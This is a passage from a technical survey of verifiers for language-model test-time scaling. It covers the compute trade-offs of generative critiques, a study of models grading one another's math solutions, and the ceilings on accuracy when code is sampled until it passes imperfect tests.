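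To check 32 solutions with 32 votes each, GenRM-CoT writes 1,024 critiques. A discriminative verifier only reads each solution once to score it. On MATH, GenRM-CoT needs 5 solutions to match a discriminative verifier that has 32, but at 32 votes it also writes 160 critiques.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, worked out when this is worth it. They had one model write both the solutions and the critiques. A model's computation is proportional to the number of tokens it writes, so if a critique is λ times as long as a solution (a different λ from the one in GenRM's loss), S solutions with V critiques each cost

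C = S(1 + λV),

measured in solutions. Their trained verifiers had learned from critiques by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which tended to be longer than the solutions, so they allowed two tokens of critique for each token of solution (λ = 2). At that rate, 32 solutions with 32 critiques each cost 32 × 65 = 2,080. For the same price, majority voting could use 2,080 solutions.

The comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on 128 MATH problems. The generative verifier matched majority voting with only a quarter as many solutions, but majority voting did better at low budgets when both methods used the same amount of computation. The verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%, which is at most about five of the 128 problems.

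Majority voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, and critiques outperform it beyond that point. Critiques helped more on hard problems, where the right answer is often in the minority, and their relative gain over majority voting there reached 30%. The results held for other model families, for a 70B model, and for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

Using critiques means deciding how to split compute between generating solutions and critiquing them. Singhi and colleagues measured the best number of solutions (S) and of critiques per solution (V) at each compute budget (C), and fitted power laws, S ∝ C^a and V ∝ C^b. They found that solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as critiques. Compute is roughly proportional to S × V when there are many critiques, so a and b add up to about 1. If 1.5 to 2 is the ratio of a to b, a budget ten times as large should go towards about 4 to 4.6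 times as many solutions, with 2.2 to 2.5 times as many critiques of each. GenRM's 32 votes for 32 solutions would then be a good split at only one budget, if at all.

These figures are for a verifier as large as the generator. If the verifier has a tenth of the generator's parameters, each token of critique takes about a tenth as much compute, and 32 critiques take as much compute as 6.4 solutions instead of 64. Written critiques are therefore most practical when a weak model judges a strong one, provided the weak model's critiques are good enough.

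### Generative against discriminative at the same budget

Majority voting and discriminative verifiers are alternatives to written critiques that use less compute. Montgomery and colleagues compared their 1.5B discriminative verifier with Heimdall, a generative verifier trained from the same 32B model that wrote the solutions. On its own, the small verifier does worse than majority voting, so they combined its scores with the vote for the comparison.

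One of the combinations, pessimistic verification, gives each answer the average score of the solutions that reached it, minus a penalty for rarity:

value = average score − α × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the number of solutions, n is how many of them gave this answer, and α is 0.5. For the six attempts at the counting problem in the first section, the answer 51 has an average score of 0.835 and a penalty of 0.30, which leaves 0.54. The more common answer 67 has a smaller penalty but an average of only 0.43, and ends at 0.20. The penalty guards against a single wrong solution with a very high score. On AIME 2025, this method reached 69.1% with 32 solutions, about the same as weighted voting.

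Scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier took 2% as much computation as writing them. Having Heimdall check each solution once took over 50% more computation than writing them. The combined method did better than Heimdall when computation was limited to less than about 2.2 × 10^16 operations per problem. By the team's figures, that limit allows about 34 solutions with discriminative scores, or 8 or 9 solutions that Heimdall checks twice. Above it, Heimdall did better because extra solutions had stopped helping.

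Measured by time on a single GPU, the combined method led Heimdall at budgets of up to 22.5 minutes per problem. Its largest lead was 15.3 points, at 13.8 minutes. By then, Heimdall could write and double-check only one solution (one takes 13.75 minutes and two take 13.9), while the combined method could write 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could handle about four solutions, the lead was down to 2.8 points.

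Heimdall's extra computation also comes largely from its size. It used 76 times as much computation as the discriminative verifier, but it has about 21 times as many parameters, so writing critiques accounts for a factor of only 3 or 4. A 1.5B generative verifier would have made the comparison closer in computation. It would still have been far slower than the discriminative verifier, because a model can read a whole solution at once but has to write a critique one token at a time.

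In *Weak Discriminative Verification Enables Strong Test-time Scaling*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues paired a 7B discriminative verifier with the same generator. Best-of-32 on AIME 2025 reached 62.7%, about two points more than with the 1.5B verifier but still below majority voting. The 7B verifier scored eight solutions in 4.1 seconds, compared with almost 18 minutes for the generative verifier.

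Fast verifiers also suit tasks for which written critiques are too slow, such as the early stopping mentioned in the first section, where a critique that takes minutes would arrive too late. Kim and colleagues score every intermediate answer to decide when to stop. With their verifier, the system reached the same accuracy as with other fast verifiers in less than half the time. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues use a generative verifier that switches between quick checks and slow, careful ones, and they train it to make the quick checks more reliable.

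### Finer scores from a prompted model, 2026

A verifier can also need fewer votes if it gets more information from each one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by prompting an ordinary model, with no additional training. Prompted judges usually write a grade, for example from 1 to 5, and the system keeps only that grade. Suppose a judge puts a probability of 60% on grade 5 and 40% on grade 4 for one solution, and 55% on 5 and 45% on 3 for another. If the system takes the most likely grade, both get a 5. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* multiplies each grade by its probability and adds up the results, which gives 4.6 and 4.1. GenRM's score is the same calculation with two grades, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No".

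They use 20 grades, average over repeated evaluations, and ask separately about three criteria: whether the work meets the specification, whether the output is right, and whether the logs show errors. Their main tests were on Terminal-Bench V2, in which AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. The verifier was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model from 2025. It saw pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one not, and the team counted how often it scored the successful one higher:

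| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| From one criterion to three | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

A judge that gave whole-number grades rated the two attempts equal in 26.7% of comparisons, and averaging 16 of its evaluations still left 5.5% tied. The probability-weighted scores never tied. One probability-weighted evaluation was about as accurate as 16 whole-number ones, so for this purpose probability weighting removes the need for most of the extra evaluations and adds almost no computation.

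Finer scoring can separate tied attempts, but it does not make the model understand more. For one pair of attempts to speed up a database query, the ordinary judge produced a tie in 88 of 100 evaluations. Weighting the same five grades by probability put the correct attempt ahead in 69 evaluations, and using 20 grades raised that to 77. In the remaining 23, the verifier preferred the attempt that had never tested its query on the real database.

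When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, the success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 rose from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain is about three tasks out of a possible eight. In 2024, prompting a model to judge had been clearly worse than training a smaller one. Here a prompted model helped a stronger generator without training or an answer key, but it needed many evaluations. Each comparison of two attempts takes 24 evaluations, because it covers three criteria and is repeated eight times. The method starts by comparing every attempt with two others, so five attempts require five comparisons, or 120 evaluations, in the first step alone.

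## Fifteen models grading one another's solutions

The 9B verifier that improved a stronger generator in 2024 was trained on that generator's own solutions. Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Salesforce, tested verifiers without such training. They prompted 15 models to judge solutions written by all 15.

The 15 models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They worked on 2,347 math problems from eight benchmarks, including GSM8K and AIME, and on 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 questions that test reasoning in ordinary language.

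Each model wrote 64 solutions to every problem, and its solve rate on that problem is the share that were correct. The average solve rate across all 15 models measures the problem's difficulty. The verifiers then judged 8 of each model's 64 solutions, four correct and four wrong if the model had written enough of each. A verifier read the problem and one solution, wrote an explanation, and finished with "Correct" or "Incorrect". With 4,444 problems, 15 generators and 8 solutions each, every verifier had over 530,000 solutions to judge, which makes about 8 million verdicts across all 15 verifiers.

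Weak models make mistakes on all kinds of problems, while strong models make them mostly on hard ones, so Zhou and colleagues compared generators on the same problems. To compare how often verifiers rejected each generator's wrong solutions, they used only problems that all 15 generators had got wrong at least once, with one wrong solution from each. For correct solutions, they used only problems that every generator had solved at least once.

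### Strong models' mistakes get through

The verifiers accepted most correct solutions, whichever model had written them. True positive rates were mostly above 0.7 and approached 1 for the strongest generators. How often the verifiers rejected wrong solutions depended much more on the generator. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. In all three subject areas, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger.

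The false positive rate therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Suppose that each generator is right half the time and that the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions. Precision is then

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.16) = 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.415) = 52% for Qwen3-32B.

Filtering adds 24 points to the weaker model's accuracy and 2 points to the stronger one's. Even a verifier that accepted every correct solution would reach only 55% with Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B could start from a solve rate of just 28% and still reach 52% after filtering. (In practice the stronger model also solves more problems, so most of its accepted solutions may well be right, but the verifier deserves little of the credit.)

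Faulty answer keys may explain some of the decline, but probably only a small part, because the drop is so large. If the key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a mistake, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. Strong generators are more likely to reach the true answer on such problems, so faulty keys would lower the rejection rate most for their solutions.

### One problem, two mistakes

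Zhou and colleagues think strong models' wrong solutions get past verifiers because they are internally consistent. A strong model may miss a case early on but then reason correctly from there. Weak models more often contradict themselves or get simple arithmetic wrong, and a verifier can notice these errors without understanding the problem very well.

In one example, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the chance that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2, which has a chance of 1/36, or if both pick odd primes, which has a chance of 25/36. The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

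Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the 10/36 probability of an odd sum and concluded that an even sum was certain. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction, rejected the solution and worked out the correct answer, 13/18. GPT-4o's only mistake was to leave out the case where both people pick 2, which gave 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B repeated GPT-4o's claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when judging Llama's.

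To test the explanation on more than a few examples, the team had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong solutions for self-contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers. Wrong solutions from stronger generators contained such errors less often. This fits the explanation, but GPT-4.1-mini is also a prompted judge and may miss contradictions in well-written solutions, as the verifiers did.

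### How much the verifier's own ability matters

Verifiers accepted more correct solutions on easier problems, but their rejection rate for wrong solutions showed no consistent trend with difficulty. This is likely because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, as GenRM-CoT did, so they reject a correct solution when their own answer is wrong.

GPT-4o did this with a problem about two bags, each holding one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball from his bag to hers. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks one of the two balls that share a color, which has a probability of 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, a far smaller model, gave this answer. GPT-4o's grading correctly stated that two of the six balls would work, but still gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the solution.

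Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini examine GPT-4o's verdicts on correct solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections involved a mistake in GPT-4o's own reference solution. Faulty reference solutions are therefore a large cause of wrong rejections, but the rest must have had other causes or involved mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

On hard multiple-choice questions, comparing answers can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. Its answer never matches a correct solution, so it rejects every correct solution. When the generator is also wrong, it picks the same wrong option about half the time, so the verifier accepts half of the wrong solutions. Its balanced accuracy is (0 + 0.5)/2, or 25%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. The verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below 50% on the hardest reasoning questions,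 some of which have only three options. Math answers are open-ended, so two wrong answers match less often.

Overall, models that solved more problems were also better judges. The relationship changed with difficulty, as the results for math show:

| Problems | Average solve rate | Balanced accuracy as verifiers get better at solving |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Rises at first, then levels off near 65% |
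| Medium | 40–50% | Rises steadily (correlation above 0.9) |
| Easy | 80–90% | Rises steadily, then steeply once verifiers solve about 90% |

A model can be much better than another at solving problems but only slightly better at judging solutions, even when the two abilities are highly correlated. On medium problems, Qwen3-32B had a solve rate of about 80% and a balanced accuracy of about 75%. A model that solved about 50% of the same problems judged with about 70% accuracy.

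The plateau on hard problems may not hold for newer models. Even the best verifiers in the study solved only about 60% of these problems, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that reliable judging requires greater solving ability. A model that solves nearly all of them might judge much better, but it still might not be a reliable verifier. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both had solve rates of nearly 100%, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. The team suspects that the gap comes from how well each model notices the subtle mistakes of strong generators.

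### Who gains from filtering

The team next used GPT-4o as a filter. For each problem, they compared a generator's solve rate across all 64 solutions with its solve rate among the solutions GPT-4o accepted. On 181 math problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points behind after. This was an unusually large reduction. Across all the problems in a subject area, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

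Gains were largest for fairly weak generators and reached at most about 10 points for strong ones. The choice of verifier also mattered less with a strong generator, where Qwen2.5-7B did nearly as well as GPT-4o because neither helped much.

Strong generators also have less room to improve. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved 93.8% of the same 181 problems without a filter, so it could have gained at most 6.2 points. With GPT-4o as the verifier, it solved 95.4%. GPT-4o solved about as many by itself (95.2%), but it used 482 tokens per solution, compared with 193 to check one of Qwen3-4B's. Someone who pays for GPT-4o by the token but can run a small model cheaply would save money by using GPT-4o only as the verifier.

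### Reasoning models, other prompts and other families

Most of the 15 models answered without the long reasoning that newer models write before they respond. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with two verifiers in reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Both still rejected fewer wrong solutions as generators became stronger, although their rejection rates seem to have fallen only to middling levels, not very low ones. Unlike the other verifiers, they caught mistakes better on easier problems than on harder ones.

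The decline also appeared with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and with two other prompts, including one with an instruction to solve the problem first. Prompts can still affect how many errors a verifier finds. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small open models can reliably find errors in written proofs when given a set of prompts that encourage different styles of grading. With the strictest prompt alone, 108 of 140 errors were found.

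The drop from 68% to 17% has another possible cause. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba, and a verifier may be more lenient towards solutions from its own model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 37 prompted models on nine benchmarks. Verification gains were smallest when models judged their own solutions and largest when they judged those of other families, with same-family solutions in between. Models that were better at solving problems accepted wrong solutions from themselves or their own family more often, and those from other families slightly less often.

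Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using numerical representations of the text. The verifier accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. Similarity may matter more than the family name, since Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families.

Training for reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy at solving problems by 35.4 points and made it a better judge of other families' solutions, but a worse judge of its own. This is probably because reasoning models check their work as they write, so they have already missed any mistake left in the final solution. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

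Using a verifier from another family helps, but it doesn't remove the problem with strong generators. GPT-4o was the only OpenAI model among the 15, so every other generator it judged came from another family, and its rejection rate still dropped sharply as those generators became stronger. The verifier and the strong generator in the primes example also came from different companies.

Adding verifiers helps less than one might hope because the same solutions tend to fool them all. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of 500 MATH problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, nine frontier models together count for about two independent votes.

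*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyzes systems in which a solution has to pass several checks in a row. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a generator's wrong solutions have a 10% chance of passing each check, and the other 20% always pass. One check accepts 28% of wrong solutions. If the checks erred independently, three of them would accept about 2%, but here they accept 20%. The system is limited by the share of mistakes that the verifier never catches, which depends on the generator. The paper therefore argues that a verifier's error rates must be measured on the generator's own mistakes.

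Verifiers can look much more reliable in tests that use artificial mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a trained verifier, accepted only 2% of wrong solutions, though it also rejected 39% of correct ones. Because the errors were introduced artificially, the test is weak evidence about how the verifier would handle a strong model's mistakes.

### Trained verifiers and new generators

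Training does not automatically solve the problem either. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to judge solutions from weak generators, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition-style math problems. They then tested these judges on solutions from stronger generators, which solved 42% to 50%. A judge saw one correct and one wrong solution from the same generator and had to pick the correct one.

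All the judges did worse on the stronger generators' solutions, with all three training methods. Retraining on strong generators' solutions consistently helped, and it reduced accuracy on the weak generators' solutions only slightly, if at all. Leniency alone does not explain these results, because a judge that has to choose between two solutions cannot accept both. Strong models' wrong solutions also seem harder to distinguish from their correct ones, at least for a judge trained on cruder mistakes.

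These findings help explain the success of the 9B verifier from 2024, which was trained on solutions from the same generator whose solutions it judged. A developer who switches to a stronger generator may need to collect new solutions and retrain the verifier.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 15-model grid with 2026 models. A rerun would need harder problems, since newer generators make few mistakes on GSM8K or MATH. The closest work is Iyengar's October 2026 replication, which used existing solutions to three sets of programming problems. False positive rates again rose with the generator's ability, although some results on code, covered in the next section, appear to conflict with this.

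Iyengar adds that for verifiers that output scores, the rise comes from the threshold. A threshold that suits a weak generator is too lenient for a stronger one, and developers can correct this by choosing a new threshold for each generator. Best-of-n uses no threshold, so it would avoid this problem. Some of what Zhou and colleagues found may have the same cause, because their verifiers accepted more of the strong generators' solutions, both right and wrong. But the judges that Singh and colleagues trained also had no threshold and still got worse, so it is unclear how much of the problem a new threshold would fix.

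The closest evidence for a 2026 generator comes from Kwok and colleagues, who got a modest gain with GPT-5.5, similar to the small gains for strong generators in the grid.

### Small verifiers that run code

A small verifier can use a computer program for some of its work. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) found that Llama-3.2-1B became much less accurate at checking calculations as the number of three-digit numbers in them grew, whereas a 3B model stayed reliable. Letting the 1B model write and run code largely removed the drop in accuracy.

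Their system has a small model write 64 solutions to each problem, then turn the reasoning in each one into a short program. The system discards solutions that disagree with their program's result, and a trained verifier scores the rest. On 500 MATH problems, a 1B generative verifier with this filter did better than an 8B one without it. Writing the programs added only about 14% to the computation needed for checking, because the verifier's critiques were already long.

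The filter helped most on problems of medium difficulty and in calculation-heavy areas such as algebra and number theory. Accuracy fell slightly at the hardest level and in geometry. Kang and colleagues note that the filter cannot recover correct solutions that it has wrongly discarded.

In these experiments the generator was no stronger than the verifier and made many calculation errors. Such a filter would probably catch fewer of a strong generator's mistakes. If a program followed GPT-4o's reasoning about the primes, it would multiply 5 by 5, divide by 36 and confirm the wrong answer of 25/36. A program that went through all 36 pairs and counted the even sums would find 26, giving 26/36. To catch mistakes like this one, a verifier has to use code to solve the problem independently of the solution's reasoning.

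## Sampling code until it passes imperfect tests

A language model can write one program after another until one passes a set of tests. Unit tests make the same two kinds of error as learned verifiers, and the limits derived below depend only on how often those errors occur. Tests are also convenient for studying these limits because researchers can recheck an accepted program by running many more tests on it.

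Repeated sampling can look powerful when tests are used to choose the program. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model from 2024, up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, above the 43% of the best single-attempt system at the time. However, the same tests were used to select and grade the solutions, so a wrong program that passed counted as a success.

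### Programs that pass but are wrong

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs written for MBPP and for HumanEval, a similar set of 164 short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier. Other researchers had added many more tests to the benchmarks to create MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and a program that passed the verifier counted as correct only if it also passed the added tests.

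Most models generated at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B, to GPT-4o. The team excluded tasks on which the two sets of tests contradicted each other or the additional tests were faulty, leaving 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks.

One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that picks out the right numbers but also converts each one to an integer, so that 2.5 becomes 2. The function passes the original tests because they contain only integers. Another task is to sort number words such as "three" and "one". Code Llama 7B wrote a program that drops repeated words, and the original tests did not catch that either.

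The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the additional tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families and came largely from tasks with poor tests. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, and the relationship was even stronger on these tasks.

The additional tests may miss bugs too, in which case even more of the accepted programs are wrong. But some of the failures are debatable. In one task with an ambiguous description, some programs raised an error when given an empty list, while the additional tests expected an empty list back. Stroebl and colleagues expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models about equally, but they did not test this.

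### A ceiling on accuracy

As before, p is the generator's solve rate on a problem, and t and f are the verifier's true and false positive rates. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. The overall probability that the verifier accepts an attempt is s = a + f(1 − p).

The system submits the first solution that the verifier accepts. It submits a correct one at attempt i if the verifier rejects the first i − 1 solutions and the next one is both correct and accepted, which has probability (1 − s)^(i − 1) × a. Adding this up over n attempts gives

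success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor, a/s, is the verifier's precision, which does not depend on n. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the n solutions, which approaches 1 as n grows. The probability of success therefore approaches the precision but never exceeds it. Iyengar proves that the same formula holds when the system draws all n solutions first and then submits one of the accepted solutions at random.

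With p = 0.3, t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a is 0.27 and s is 0.41, so the ceiling is 0.27/0.41, or about 66%:

| Attempts | Coverage | Success with the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| 100 | 100% | 66% |

With one attempt, the verifier lowers the success rate from 30% to 27%, because it rejects a tenth of the correct solutions and the system has no other to submit. By the tenth attempt, the success rate is close to its maximum. Ten attempts would almost certainly include a correct solution, but in most of the failures the system has already accepted a wrong one and stopped.

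If f is 0, as with a sound proof checker, the ceiling is 100% for any t above 0, and rejecting correct solutions only increases the number of attempts needed. If f is above 0, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the ceiling, because the system keeps sampling and may then accept a wrong solution. In the example, halving t to 0.45 lowers the ceiling from 66% to 49%.

Developers often have no human-written tests for their code and must have a model write them. Such tests may reject correct programs as well as miss bugs. The tests in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment almost never rejected a correct program, because the team had removed the tasks where this happened. They leave model-written tests to later work.

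The formula applies to one problem at a time, and a benchmark's ceiling is the average of its problems' ceilings, which can differ widely. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests on each problem's public tests. For most problems no wrong programs passed, but for a few problems many did. More sampling can keep helping on most problems long after it has stopped helping on those few.

The ceiling also limits how far sampling can make up for a weak generator. If a stronger model solves a problem 70% of the time on its first attempt, the weaker generator in the example can't match it, no matter how many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found several models whose passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single, unfiltered attempts.

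The exact ceiling is uncertain for the weakest models. Even after 1,000 attempts per task, the model Command Light had written no passing program for a substantial fraction of the HumanEval tasks, so it is unknown what share of its passing programs on those tasks would be correct.

### When another attempt is not worth making

In the formula, success never falls as n grows, because submitting a wrong solution counts the same as submitting none. In practice, a wrong program that passes its tests may do more damage than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to each correct submission, −c to each wrong one, and 0 to submitting nothing. They tried values of c from 0 to 8, allowed up to 200 attempts per HumanEval task, and ignored the cost of computation.

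With c = 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models tested. Across the experiments, the best limit was often below ten. When c was high enough, it was zero, meaning the model was not worth using.

This is because some tasks are much harder than others. A model solves the easy ones in its first few attempts, so a task that is still unsolved after several attempts is probably hard. On a hard task, most programs are wrong, and a larger share of those that pass the tests are wrong than on an easy task.

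The team illustrates this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives the following chances for each attempt, assuming that all earlier ones failed the tests:

| Attempt | Task is hard | Attempt is correct and passes | Attempt is wrong and passes |
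|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

Here c is the harm from accepting a wrong program divided by the benefit from accepting a correct one. Another attempt is worth making if the chance that it produces a correct program that passes the tests is more than c times the chance that it produces a wrong one that passes. The ratio of the two chances is about 5.1 on the first attempt, 1.4 on the second and 0.7 on the third, and it eventually settles near 0.6. The system should therefore make at most two attempts if c = 1, one if c = 2 and none if c = 6. If c is below about 0.6, every further attempt is worth making.

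The best limit therefore depends heavily on the application, and Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate c for any real use. The best limit also varies between models, and they could not explain why. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models, it rose more gradually, and the best limits were much higher, especially when c was low.

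Wrong programs that passed the tests also broke the requested conventions for naming, commenting and line length more often than correct programs did.

### How best-of-n can get worse

When a verifier only accepts or rejects, extra attempts don't change how reliable an accepted solution is. In best-of-n, however, the highest score tends to rise as n grows, so a larger n works like a stricter threshold. Accuracy then depends increasingly on the few solutions the verifier scores highest.

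Suppose a verifier gives only three scores, and one sample falls into each group with these probabilities:

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.001 | 0.004 | 20% |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.05 | 80% |
| Low | 0.1 | 0.645 | 13% |

A middle score is a good sign. A top score is rare, one sample in 200, and usually belongs to a wrong solution that the verifier finds unusually convincing. All n samples score below the top with probability 0.995^n, and all of them score low with probability 0.745^n. From these one can work out where the highest score will be, and then how often best-of-n is right if it breaks ties at random:

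| n | Highest score is low | Highest is middle | Highest is top | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 25.0% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 89.8% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 60.6% | 39.4% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 20% |

Accuracy peaks at about 75% with around 14 samples, then declines until best-of-1,000 is less accurate than a single sample. Accuracy with OpenAI's 2021 verifiers also fell after 400 samples, although the published results do not show whether the scores had this pattern.

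For a single problem, a larger n can make best-of-n worse only if, somewhere in the score range, solutions with higher scores are less reliable than solutions with lower ones. The verifier's AUROC of 0.79 does not reveal this flaw, because the unreliable group with the highest scores contains so few samples.

A score threshold would avoid the decline. If the system accepts any solution with a middle or top score, 79% of the solutions it accepts are correct (0.201/0.255). It needs about four attempts on average (1/0.255) to find a solution it accepts. Best-of-4 also takes four attempts but is right only 58% of the time.

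Dorner and colleagues prove under weak assumptions that sampling until a score passes a threshold beats best-of-n at the same average computation. The two methods approach the same accuracy as computation grows without limit. In the example, a threshold that admits only top scores takes 200 attempts on average and leads to the same 20%. With a threshold, however, nobody knows in advance how many attempts a problem will take, and the attempts are harder to run in parallel.

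Best-of-n can also do better than a fixed threshold when the number of attempts is limited. Iyengar compared the two methods on patches for real software issues, with a language model scoring the patches. With 16 attempts, best-of-n's solve rate was 4.4 points higher than that of the best of three fixed thresholds. A threshold sometimes rejected every patch, which counted as a failure, while best-of-n always submitted one.

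### Two measures of false positives

The findings on code need not contradict the experiment in which 15 models graded one another's solutions, because the two results use different denominators. In that experiment, verifiers accepted wrong solutions more often when they came from stronger generators, whereas in the code findings weaker models produced more false positives.

Zhou and colleagues measured the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, which is f. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, which is one minus precision. A stronger generator can have a higher f and still have better precision, because it writes fewer wrong solutions in the first place. With t = 0.9 for both generators and invented values for p and f:

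| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate (p) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of wrong solutions accepted (f) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Precision | 79% | 90% |
| Verification gain | 49 points | 10 points |

The stronger generator's mistakes pass four times as often, but its accepted solutions are more reliable. The verifier still does much less for it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* gives a formula for how far this kind of filtering falls short of perfect selection. When nothing restricts how selective the system may be, it can be rearranged to give the gain directly:

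gain = p(1 − p)(t − f)/s.

The gain is smaller for the stronger generator because its high solve rate makes p(1 − p) small and its high f makes t − f small.

Iyengar's results show that this happens with real programs. He calculated f from the HumanEval programs that Stroebl and colleagues released. Across 17 models, f rose almost in step with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the pattern was the same on MBPP. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier result, but f rises with ability while the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls.

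A likely reason for the rise is that a weak model's wrong programs often fail on ordinary inputs, which even a few tests cover. A strong model's mistakes may occur mostly on unusual inputs that only the additional tests cover.

### Setting the threshold again for each generator

This rise can disappear for verifiers that output scores once each generator has its own threshold. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and by the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems. With one fixed threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 accepted the stronger generator's wrong answers more often. When he set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what one would expect if there were no difference.

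This suggests that the reward models gave higher scores to all of the stronger generator's solutions, whether or not they were correct. Pass/fail tests have no threshold to raise, so the only remedy is to write more or better tests.

The result covers only two generators from one family, on one set of problems. Choosing the new threshold also requires answers from the new generator that are known to be correct. Developers can get these from problems with an answer key, but they can't be sure the same threshold suits harder problems that lack one.

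### Predicting large n from small n

Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge of the verifier, it is generally impossible to predict what thousands of samples per problem would achieve from the results of a few, because small samples give little information about the strict end of the verifier's ROC curve. Developers would like to make such predictions because drawing a few samples takes little compute.

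For sampling until acceptance, they show that any accuracy measured up to some level of computation is compatible with either an eventual rise to 100% or an eventual fall to zero, depending on the verifier. Assuming that higher-scoring solutions are always at least as likely to be correct rules out a decline, but accuracy could still either stop improving or reach 100%. A similar result holds for best-of-n.

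A small change to the top group of the verifier with three scores can greatly change accuracy at large n. If we swap the group's two numbers, so that 0.004 are correct and 0.001 are wrong, and adjust the low group slightly to keep the solve rate the same, accuracy at n = 10 rises from 74% to 76%. That difference is smaller than the margin of error on a benchmark of 100 problems, but at n = 1,000 accuracy rises from 20% to 80%.

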